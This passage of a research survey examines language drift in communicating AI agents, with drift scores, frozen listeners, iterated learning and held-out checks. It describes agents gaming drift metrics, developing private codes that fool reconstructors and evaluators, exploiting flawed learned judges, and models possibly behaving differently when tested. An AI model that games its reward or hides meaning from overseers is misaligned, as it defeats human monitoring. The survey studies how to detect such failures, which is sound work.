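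The researchers compared two versions of each of three kinds of speaker, one under little or no pressure to keep its language ordinary and the other under stronger pressure. The pressure came from a KL penalty for the fine-tuned speaker, and from training on human captions alongside the game for the multi-task speaker. The reranker chose among captions from a fixed model, and its stronger version also took into account the probability that model assigned to each caption.

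| Speaker | Language pressure | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood given the picture | Word overlap | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | −442.0 | −279.6 | 0.33 | 62% |
| Fine-tuned | KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Multi-task | Weak | −18.1 | −19.7 | 0.78 | 71% |
| Multi-task | Strong | −10.7 | −10.6 | 0.63 | 69% |
| Reranker | None | −10.2 | −8.8 | 0.71 | 81% |
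| Reranker | Caption probability | −9.0 | −7.9 | 0.78 | 78% |

The KL penalty fixed a speaker whose messages had turned into strings of repeated words, and people then understood it better. In the other two pairs, stronger pressure raised both likelihoods, but human success fell slightly. Those declines could be chance, since each success rate comes from 400 human judgements and has a standard error of about two percentage points. The scores were therefore useful for detecting a complete breakdown but not for choosing between speakers whose messages were already mostly readable.

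A score computed only from the message cannot detect changes in how the listener responds to it. In MiniRTS, the instructor could choose only among the 500 commands that human players had used most often, so every message was ordinary English. Jacob and colleagues measured drift in the executor's response. The text "create swordman" gets the same score whichever unit the executor then builds.

### What agents learned when likelihood was part of the reward

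The translation game is the closest available test of the claim that rewarding a drift score favours drift that the score misses. When Lee and colleagues added such a score, the likelihood of the English message, to the speaker's reward, drift fell considerably, with English BLEU rising from 12.4 to 21.6.

The improvement was uneven. The next table shows, for four types of word, how often the speaker produced a word that appeared in the human English reference. The researchers measured this on talks rather than picture captions.

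| Reward | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| Task and likelihood | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Task, likelihood and image score | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

Rewarding likelihood restored determiners, such as "the" and "a", but hardly changed nouns and verbs, and adjectives became less accurate. In one example, an old man wearing a black jacket became "a old man in a jacket", without the colour. The speaker also added stray quotation marks, which are common in the texts used to train language models but rare in picture captions. Adding them was probably an easy way to raise the likelihood of its messages.

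Speakers trained with the likelihood reward produced messages that were slightly more probable under the language model than those of speakers that also had the image score, but further from the human captions. A developer who used likelihood as the drift score to choose between them would have picked the speakers that had drifted more.

The image score rewarded messages from which another learned model, trained to match captions with pictures, could identify the right picture. Adding it to the likelihood reward raised English BLEU by another 2 points. Results varied by one to two points between the three training runs of each version, but the image score helped with all four language models the researchers tried, so the effect is probably real. They saw no word swaps like "punk" for "child" in these messages.

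The image score alone gave an English BLEU of only 14.2. This may be partly because BLEU emphasizes wording, while a message can convey the content of a picture in broken English. The choice of language model mattered more than the image score did. With a language model trained on picture captions instead of Wikipedia text, the likelihood reward alone gave an English BLEU of 25.1. Such a model assigns higher likelihood to the nouns and adjectives that captions normally contain, so its likelihood is a better test of this kind of message.

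Rewarding likelihood and the image score improved the messages on an independent measure. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which any drift score becomes useless as soon as agents train on it. But the developer needed the independent measure to see the improvement, because likelihood alone would have given the wrong ranking.

### Freezing the listener

A developer can also change the training instead of adding a drift score to the reward. One option is to freeze the listener after it has learned from human language, so that it cannot learn a private meaning for "left". Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions that distinguished the two pictures, froze it, and used it to reward four kinds of speaker. The table compares these speakers with ones trained alongside a listener that was still learning. Each cell gives the speaker's success rate with the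 listener it trained with, then with people.

| Speaker | Learning listener: agent / human | Frozen listener: agent / human |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | 79% / 69% | 81% / 75% |
| Multi-task, weak pressure | 94% / 71% | 80% / 68% |
| Reranker | 92% / 81% | 93% / 86% |
| Reranker with a model of the listener | 83% / 86% | 88% / 87% |

Freezing the listener narrowed but did not close the gap between agents and people for the first three speakers. The multi-task speaker still did 12 points better with the frozen listener than with people. A frozen listener is a learned model with its own errors, which a speaker can learn to exploit, just as a policy can exploit a judge's.

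Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, combined a frozen listener with a likelihood-based score. Their speaker summarizes a passage, and the listener answers a question using only the summary. The reward is the ROUGE overlap between the listener's answer $a$ and the correct answer $a^*$, minus a penalty:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{ROUGE}(a,a^*)-\lambda\,\frac{S(\text{summary})}{S(\text{passage})}$$

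Here $S$ is surprisal, the negative log-probability of a text under the listener's model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Surprisal grows with both length and unusual wording. In other runs, the researchers replaced surprisal with length alone.

The length penalty led the speaker to write with few function words. The frozen listener did little to prevent this, because it answered only slightly less accurately when the researchers removed all the common function words from the original passages. With the surprisal penalty, the summaries stayed close to the speaker's original grammar. This is mildly encouraging for adding a drift score to the reward, but the training lasted only 240 steps with a small model, and nobody checked whether people understood the summaries the same way the listener did.

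### Repeated imitation

Freezing an agent can also limit what the pair achieves. In the version of the translation game that Lu and colleagues used, freezing the speaker held the improvement in German BLEU to 5.3 points, less than half of what joint training achieved. Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, lets both agents adapt but repeatedly passes the language on to a fresh copy of the speaker:

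1. Copy the current pair, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student listener on the task with the new student speaker held fixed, then start again.

The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Learners with limited practice pick up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so irregular usage that a teacher has developed tends to disappear. In most rounds, the student's English was indeed more probable under a language model than its teacher's. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary training, English BLEU dropped sharply while the task score kept rising.

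They compared this method with a simpler one that adds a supervised loss on the original human translations to the task loss. With a low weight on the human data, German improved by 11.8 points but English got worse. Higher weights stopped the drift and gave English scores up to 1.2 points above those of iterated learning, but German was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

The evidence about meaning is less clear. Likelihood improved by 11% under iterated learning, but a model that had to pick the right picture from 20 using the English message did no better than before training. Some messages were still inaccurate, and rare words still caused drift. The method might also preserve a shifted meaning if the teacher uses it consistently. If a teacher always used "tree" for the ground, a student could learn that as easily as the normal usage. Still, the training objective did not include English BLEU or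 the picture test, so both were more useful as evidence than a rewarded drift score would have been.

### One executor for several tasks

Jacob and colleagues gave the executor several instructors, each with its own task. They first analysed a game with two possible observations, two messages ("push red" and "push blue") and two buttons. The instructor sends the message that names the correct button with probability $\theta_I$, and the executor obeys the literal meaning with probability $\theta_E$. If a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

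$$J=\theta_I\theta_E+(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

The pair earns the full reward if both parameters equal 1, which is ordinary English, or if both equal 0, which is a reversed code. Apart from a constant factor, gradient training changes the parameters at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12\qquad\frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac12$$

The researchers prove that the pair ends up with the reversed code whenever $\theta_I+\theta_E<1$ at the start, so even an executor that understands English fairly well can drift. If $\theta_E$ starts at 0.7 and $\theta_I$ at 0.2, the poor instructor lowers $\theta_E$ at a rate of 0.3, while the executor raises $\theta_I$ at only 0.2.

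A second instructor can handle a version of the task in which the correct buttons are swapped. If both instructors start with the same parameter, their effects on the executor initially cancel, so the instructors adapt to the executor instead. The drift then disappears for any executor that starts above 0.5. The proof requires this identical start and covers only these very simple agents.

The researchers created variants of MiniRTS by changing how strong each unit was against the others. They trained one executor on three variants, with a separate instructor for each, and another on the original game alone. To test for drift, they paired each executor with an instructor that had learned only from human players. The executor trained on three variants won 60.7% of these games, while the one trained only on the original game won 48.4%.

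Part of that difference comes from extra practice, because the multitask executor played the same number of games in each variant and so three times as many overall. When the single-task executor also played three times as many games, it won 59.2%. With three other unfamiliar instructors and equal practice, the multitask executor led by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

The researchers also checked directly whether each executor built the unit named in the command. The probability of building a different unit, summed over unit types, was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Training on several tasks therefore reduced the shift in meaning by about a third in this game.

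### Three theorems about drift and reward

A perfect drift score would avoid the errors discussed so far, but keeping language ordinary might still reduce task reward. Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller prove a result of this kind in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, an October 2026 preprint. They study a single language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Only a correct answer earns a reward, so the reasoning is in a similar position to an agent's message.

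They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as its average KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, and both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. The human distribution comes first, the reverse of the usual KL penalty, so drift is large when the model rarely writes what people would write. A model that wrote like people half the time and gibberish the other half would have a drift of at most 0.69 nats, while one that always repeated the same ordinary sentence could have a far higher drift.

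The first theorem is that reinforcement learning on answers sets no upper limit on drift. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller build a model that always gives the most likely answer but precedes it with the reasoning a person would be least likely to write. They then mix it into the starting model in increasing proportions. The reward never falls below its starting value, while drift grows without bound.

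The second theorem is that supervised training on a fixed set of texts does put a finite limit on how far the model can drift from human language, as long as the model keeps fitting those texts at least as well as it did at the start. The limit depends on how much the training texts differ from human language and may be very large.

Their third theorem concerns the cost of preventing drift. For any limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

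$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\text{reward}(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\text{reward}(\pi)$$

The proof relies on the fact that a model with the maximum reward gives only the likeliest answer. The researchers assume that people give every possible answer with some probability, however small. A model that never gives some of those answers has infinite drift by their definition, so any model with finite drift falls short of the maximum reward.

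This may mean little in practice. Suppose people answer a question correctly 99% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would. If the model is also right 99% of the time, its drift is zero. If its error rate falls to one in a thousand, the drift is 0.014 nats, and at one in a million it is 0.082. The drift would grow without limit as errors became rarer, but a reader would find nothing strange in the reasoning, because all the drift comes from the model being more reliable than people.

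Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They argue that it still counts, because a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then correctly answered a problem that people usually get wrong would be using the words in a different sense. This argument is fair for very hard problems but weaker for an instruction such as "take the left door", which people can easily phrase correctly.

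The researchers say they have not established how much drift a practical task requires. Limiting drift could reduce task performance negligibly or severely, depending on the task. The result also doesn't show that training follows the best trade-off. In the translation game, agents with extra rewards for their English drifted less and did better at the task. This is compatible with the theorem because the agents without those rewards were far from the best possible policy.

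Their experiments test whether reinforcement learning causes more drift than supervised training. They trained three small models on grade-school arithmetic, with five runs per method. Other models tried to guess each answer from the first part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its first answer, which supports the researchers' view that drift arises when a model has to learn something new. The researchers did not test the third theorem, and they used other models' judgements in place of human readers.

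### A real cost or a gamed score?

The third theorem concerns true drift and would hold even if the developer could measure drift perfectly. It differs from Goodhart's law, which applies to a measured proxy that can stay high while true drift grows. Sullivan and Koller explicitly leave reward hacking out of their analysis.

The invented example can show both effects. If a perfect score gave the fluent text with shifted meanings 0.30 instead of 0.88, plain English would earn the highest combined reward at any weight above about 0.47, and task reward would fall from the private code's 0.90 to 0.60. The theorem describes this kind of loss. With the flawed score and a weight of 1, task reward falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, and the score rises from 0.20 to 0.88. The developer seems to have kept the language ordinary with almost no loss of task reward, but people still can't read the messages correctly.

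A developer might therefore suspect that agents have gamed a drift score if it improves without any loss of task reward. This isn't proof, since Lee and colleagues' agents improved on both measures when likelihood became part of the reward. A loss of task reward doesn't prove that meaning is intact either, because the agents may be giving up useful messages to exploit small errors in the score.

### The missing experiment

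Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains communicating agents with BERTScore, BLEURT or a language-model judge as a drift penalty. Lee and colleagues' image score is the nearest equivalent, but it compares messages with pictures and dates from 2019.

Two recent projects also come close to adding a drift score to the reward. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later steps read the output of earlier ones. One of its rewards comes from a frozen language-model judge, which rates from 0 to 1 whether an output is grounded in its prompt, consistent and plausible for its role. The judge does not compare the output's language with ordinary usage, so its rating is not a drift penalty.

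*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a judge's scores to train a model to write conversation, and it gives examples of reward hacking. The strongest judge in its tests, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings of intentionality and style at only 0.34 and 0.35. Because that judge was expensive to run, the researchers used the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B for training. The model learned to imitate human dialogue, though, and did not have to get a listener to do anything.

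Applying these results from translation and answer grading to communicating agents is therefore an inference, and some failures may not carry over. The translation model optimized against BLEURT collapsed into producing a single hotel review. With communicating agents, the task reward would push against such a collapse, because a listener that receives the same message every time can't tell which door to take. But it might not rule out a variant. The translation model produced two versions of the review that differed by one capital letter, and two agents could in principle use such a difference to signal left or right.

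Agents are also harder to check than translation models because a translation has a fixed source text and its words keep their usual meaning for the reader. With the "swordman" commands and "Mike has a hat", the receiving agent changed how it interpreted the message, which could happen without gaming any score in the reward.

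## Checking meaning with measures kept out of training

Once agents have trained on a score, the developer needs other evidence that their messages still convey the intended meaning. The easiest option is to use a second scorer that wasn't used in training. For example, if the reward included BERTScore, the developer could grade the final messages with MetricX. This helps only if the two scorers make different mistakes.

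A metric kept out of training often misses the same errors as the metric being optimized. BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET and MetricX all build on language models pretrained on similar text, so several of them may treat "left" and "right" as near-equivalents. The last three also learn from human ratings of translations, largely from the same WMT competitions. Kim and colleagues found that all eight metrics they tested missed wrong names in the reference. Those errors reversed up to 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine translation systems. A developer who used one of these metrics to check another would probably miss swapped names too.

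### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, measured how choosing outputs by one metric affects the others. They use the term metric interference for cases where the same metric, or a related one, first influences a system's output and then evaluates it. For a source $x$, a translation $h(x)$ and a reference $r$, the score under interference is

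$$\hat q=\mathcal{M}\big(x,\;h(x;\mathcal{M}'),\;r\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the metric that evaluates the translation and $\mathcal{M}'$ is the one that influenced it.

In their main experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric picked one through minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method scores each candidate against the others as if they were references and keeps the one with the best average. The selection is fairly mild and doesn't change the model's weights. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. The baseline takes the most probable word at each step. MetricX estimates errors here, so lower scores are better.

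| Translation chosen by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

A developer who chose translations by COMET and checked them with xCOMET or MetricX would see an improvement, even though BLEU fell by four points. COMET and BLEURT gave conflicting results in this translation direction, but in the other three, scores improved on all the learned metrics whether translations were chosen by COMET or BLEURT. Some of the improvement is probably real, because earlier studies that Pombal and colleagues cite found that people prefer translations chosen this way, but the scores can't show how much.

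To isolate the distortion, the researchers compared scores for individual sentences. When they switched to a model ten times larger, without using a metric to choose translations, COMET and the character-overlap metric chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they chose translations by COMET score, that share dropped to about 63%, and in about a third of sentences COMET improved but chrF did not. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but less.

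Correlation on ordinary translations is a poor guide to which metrics will share this distortion. COMET correlated about equally with BLEU (0.67) and MetricX (0.69), but selecting translations with COMET improved MetricX scores and worsened BLEU scores.

Language-model judges had the same problem. When a judge called Prometheus 2 chose Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06. A second judge's rating also rose slightly, but COMET and chrF scores fell.

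Human ratings confirmed that the inflated scores were misleading. In the 2024 WMT competition, automatic metrics ranked a system that chose its translations by COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked this system against its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people. COMET scored 0.828. Two other learned metrics, MetricX (0.822) and xCOMET (0.820), did no better, and chrF, which measures character overlap, did much worse (0.596).

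MintAdjust, the researchers' correction, uses a translation's scores on several other metrics to predict the score COMET would normally give it. It is trained on translations that no metric helped to choose. It was as accurate as COMET overall (0.828) and slightly more accurate on the strongest systems (0.685 versus 0.678).

Interference was weaker when the researchers used a metric only to select training data. They trained small models on 80,000 examples that different metrics had selected from a pool of 10 million. For English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. In the other three translation directions, nearly every metric gave its best score to the model trained on examples selected by CometKiwi, a metric related to COMET that doesn't use reference translations.

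The organizers of the 2025 competition warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among outputs, and said that human evaluation would replace it (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). Professional annotators carried out that evaluation (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

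If the held-out score falls while the training score rises, that is a good reason to read the messages, but a rise in both is only weak evidence that meaning has survived. The held-out scorer should also work differently from the one used in training. For example, a classifier trained to detect contradictions could check messages optimized for BERTScore.

### Resemblance and use

Metrics and most judges measure how much a message resembles a reference. Another approach tests whether someone who relies on the message does the right thing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how far the two can differ in *Beyond State Consistency*. They worked with models that predict the text of the next page in a simulated online shop for a shopping agent to read. From some pages they removed products the agent didn't need, and from others the product it was looking for. In the table, a higher score means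 the removal was less serious according to that check.

| Check | Irrelevant products removed | Target product removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Behaviour of a frozen agent | 0.763 | 0.100 |

BERTScore and the judge both preferred the page that made the agent's next action impossible, because most of its text was unchanged. The judge saw only the content, so one that knew the agent's task might have done better. The third check compares the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that a frozen agent gives to the correct next action $a$ after reading each version:

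$$R=-\big|\,\ell(a\mid\text{altered page})-\ell(a\mid\text{real page})\,\big|$$

A developer could apply this to messages by treating the choice of a door as the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frozen listener gives the left door a probability of 0.90 after "take the left door", 0.88 after a faithful rewording and 0.05 after "take the right door". $R$ is then about −0.02 for the rewording and −2.9 for the reversal, so the reversal gets a far worse score than it does from BERTScore.

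### People in the listener's place

If people are meant to understand the messages, the most direct test is to have people act on them. Each person gets a message and the same choice of actions as the listener, but doesn't see the agents' earlier messages, which might reveal a private code. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, this test found a gap of eight percentage points between the agent listener and people, even though people had written every caption.

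People also misread ordinary messages, so the developer needs a comparison group of human-written messages about the same situations. Small differences take many judgements to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 680 judgements for each group of messages. At a minute per judgement, the total of about 1,360 would take nearly 23 hours.

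A reader's actions test only the part of a message that affects the choice. If the message is "take the left door because the right one is locked", a person will choose correctly even if the right door is unlocked.

### A fresh listener

Testing messages on a listener that never trained with the speaker costs less than using human readers. The listener can be an existing language model or a new one that the developer trains on human messages. The best evidence for this test comes from natural-language autoencoders, which are structured much like a speaker and listener. A verbalizer model describes another model's activation in words, and a reconstructor model predicts the activation from that description. The verbalizer earns reward when the reconstruction is accurate.

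Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that false text could also contain that information. They note that the reward does not require readable English. The text stays readable because the verbalizer was first trained on ordinary summaries and a KL penalty then keeps it close to that style.

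Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with short synthetic texts made by filling in a template, so the true content was always known. For each claim $c$ in a description $z$, the test changes only that claim and measures how much the reconstruction score $\tilde r$ falls:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the reconstructor was relying on the claim. In all five runs with standard training, it came to rely on false claims. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which a wrong word reliably stood for something else.

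Replacing the reconstructor with an independent one exposed the code. In the parts of the descriptions that carried the code, the original reconstructor relied on 53–89% of the claims, while the independent one relied on only 8–23%. The independent one still relied on the true claims, so it was not simply worse at using the descriptions. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded templates, gave nearly the same results. This is clear evidence that testing with an independent reconstructor can reveal a private code, although the texts were artificial and the models small.

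A developer training agents to communicate should also test the fresh listener on human-written messages. If the listener chooses the right door after 90% of those messages but after only 70% of the trained speaker's, its own limitations can't easily explain the difference. A high score on the speaker's messages is less conclusive, because a fresh listener built on the same pretrained model as the agents may interpret unusual wording the way they do, even when a person would not.

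### Questions answered from the message alone

Questions can test parts of a message that don't affect any action. One model answers them from the message alone, and another compares the answers with what the speaker observed. Each question takes two model calls, plus the work of writing it. Asking the same questions without the message shows how many answers the first model can guess.

This test misses anything the questions don't ask about. Zhao and colleagues used such questions to train a model that reconstructs texts from activations. After four rounds with activations from a Llama model, the average score on the questions had risen from 0.458 to 0.608. They then tested the model on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text that was not in its training data. The share of reconstructions that conveyed the main complaint was 51%, up from 38% before training on the questions.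 But the share that conveyed the patient's age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, and the share that conveyed the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as guessing without any text.

The researchers suggest that the rewards rarely emphasized details of this kind. A developer should therefore write new questions for the final check, including some about details that the agents' task doesn't depend on.

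### Certifying words one at a time

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes a protocol that tests individual words. Two agents see the same events, such as pictures or posts awaiting moderation, and each says whether a word applies, doesn't apply or is unclear. A public record of the answers lets outsiders repeat the calculation. If the agents both give a definite answer in $k$ cases and contradict each other in $c$ of them, the protocol calculates an upper limit on their true rate of disagreement:

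$$u=\frac{2c+z^2+z\sqrt{z^2+4c\,(1-c/k)}}{2\,(k+z^2)}$$

Here $z$ sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. A word passes if $u$ is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, and both agents give definite answers often enough. For important decisions, the agents use only the words that passed.

With no contradictions, the formula requires 52 comparisons to certify a word at the 5% threshold, while an exact calculation requires 59. The formula is an approximation, although the paper presents the limit as guaranteed at the chosen confidence level.

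The simulations used six colour words and added random errors to some of the answers. The table gives the disagreement rates with all six words and with certified words only.

| Difference between the agents | All words | Certified words only | Average number certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from random errors | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Some words differ in meaning | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Meanings are random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

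Certification reduced disagreement by 72% and 96% in the two cases where meanings differed. The 96% overstates the benefit, because in 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings no word passed. The protocol was right to reject those words, but the agents had none left to use. Even agents with identical meanings lost more than two of their six words on average.

Another test in the paper used two copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned to moderate content by different standards. Two of six words, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Using only those words cut disagreement by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. But the test used only 50 events, which gives at most 100 comparisons for the two words and fewer than three disagreements, so the reduction could easily be chance.

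A word's certification no longer holds once an agent starts using the word differently. In another simulation, one agent's use of a word shifted after certification, and disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting on new events removed the word from the certified set and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The paper also sketches a way to restore such a word by having one agent adopt the other's meaning and then repeating the test.

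The protocol assumes that agents answer during the test as they would in use. The paper considers current systems incapable of sustained deception, but Šekrst and Geld discuss evidence that a language model's internal states already reflect whether it is being tested or used normally. The protocol also certifies words one at a time, so two agents may agree on what "high" and "risk" mean but disagree on "high-risk".

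For a developer who wants readable messages, the bigger problem is that the protocol measures whether the agents agree with each other. If both use "tree" to mean the ground, they never contradict each other, and the word passes. To catch this, one of the two parties would have to be a person or a frozen model that stands in for one. Using a person to check a vocabulary of 500 words, with 52 comparisons per word, would take at least 26,000 answers, so it is practical only for a small set of critical words.

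### What 300 messages can show

Suppose a developer samples 300 messages from the final policy, has people check them, and finds no changed meanings. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the messages are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When none of $n$ messages fails, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

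The 1% limit assumes that the messages fail independently and that the checkers notice every changed meaning. If the 300 messages come from 30 conversations and messages within a conversation tend to fail together, the sample may provide little more information than 30 independent messages, which would raise the limit to about 9.5%. If the messages are independent but the checkers notice only half of the changed meanings, the limit doubles to 2%.

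The result applies only to the policy tested and to situations like those in the sample. A speaker tested in rooms with two doors may fail in rooms with three. Further training produces a different policy, so the old result no longer applies, even if the new messages look similar. A 1% limit on the failure rate allows up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 messages.

### Warning signs during training

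Human checks are too slow to run at every step, but a developer can log several cheaper measurements throughout training:

- **Scores parting.** The training score rises while a measure outside the reward falls, as when Yan and colleagues' model gained 15% on BLEURT and its BLEU score dropped to almost zero.
- **Outputs repeating.** The policy gives the same text for different inputs, as with the BLEURT-trained model's hotel review, or copies its input, as in some of Liu and colleagues' runs with a quality-estimation reward.
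- **Length collapsing.** Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens in the mathematics run where the model learned to answer "Thought Process:".
- **KL divergence surging.** In that same run, the distance from the starting model rose sharply despite a KL penalty.

These signs are easier to interpret if the policy describes the same few hundred situations at every checkpoint, because changes in the messages then can't come from changes in the situations. The signs are reasons to investigate, but they don't prove that the policy is gaming the score. In Zhao and colleagues' four rounds of training, the share of texts consisting at least half of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, and the average length grew from 27 to 49 words. Yet the texts also answered more questions correctly.

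A policy can also change what its words mean without showing most of these signs. Saying "right" for "left" changes neither the length nor the variety of the messages, and may barely raise the KL divergence. Regular tests with a fresh listener would be more likely to catch the change.

### How a held-out check becomes a target

A check can lose its value even if it never enters the reward, because developers use it to decide which version of a policy to keep. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 300 messages each, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 1%. Each has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint looks perfect is

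$$1-(1-0.049)^{20}\approx63\%$$

Choosing that checkpoint and reporting its result would therefore be misleading. If it passed another test on 300 new messages, the 1% limit would apply again.

Testing on new messages removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of repeatable errors in the check. If a fresh listener wrongly takes "the marked door" to mean the left one, checkpoints that use this phrase for the left door will score better on every sample. Choosing once among 20 checkpoints favours such phrases only slightly. But developers also use the same check to set reward weights and learning rates and to decide when to stop, and each new round of training starts from the previous winner. The effects of these choices can add up, much as they do when a reward favours the same phrases.

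Making a check part of the reward speeds this up. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. Huang and colleagues trained their shop simulator with a reward based on the behaviour of a frozen Qwen3-8B agent. To test the simulator, they took the tasks an agent could solve in the real shop, had the agent plan its actions in the simulator, and measured the share of tasks it still solved when it repeated those actions in the real shop. The gain carried over to other agents but was largest for Qwen3-8B, which had supplied the reward. The share rose from 34.5% to 48.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o, and by one to three points for two other agents.

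The final evidence should come from a check that did not influence any earlier decision. For example, Liu and colleagues ran a human comparison after tuning their reward with spBLEU.

A developer of communicating agents could use one fresh listener for everyday decisions and reserve a different listener, a new set of situations and a group of human readers for the release test. If the messages fail and the developer retrains the agents until they pass, the release test has also become a selection criterion, and the next attempt needs new situations and a new listener.
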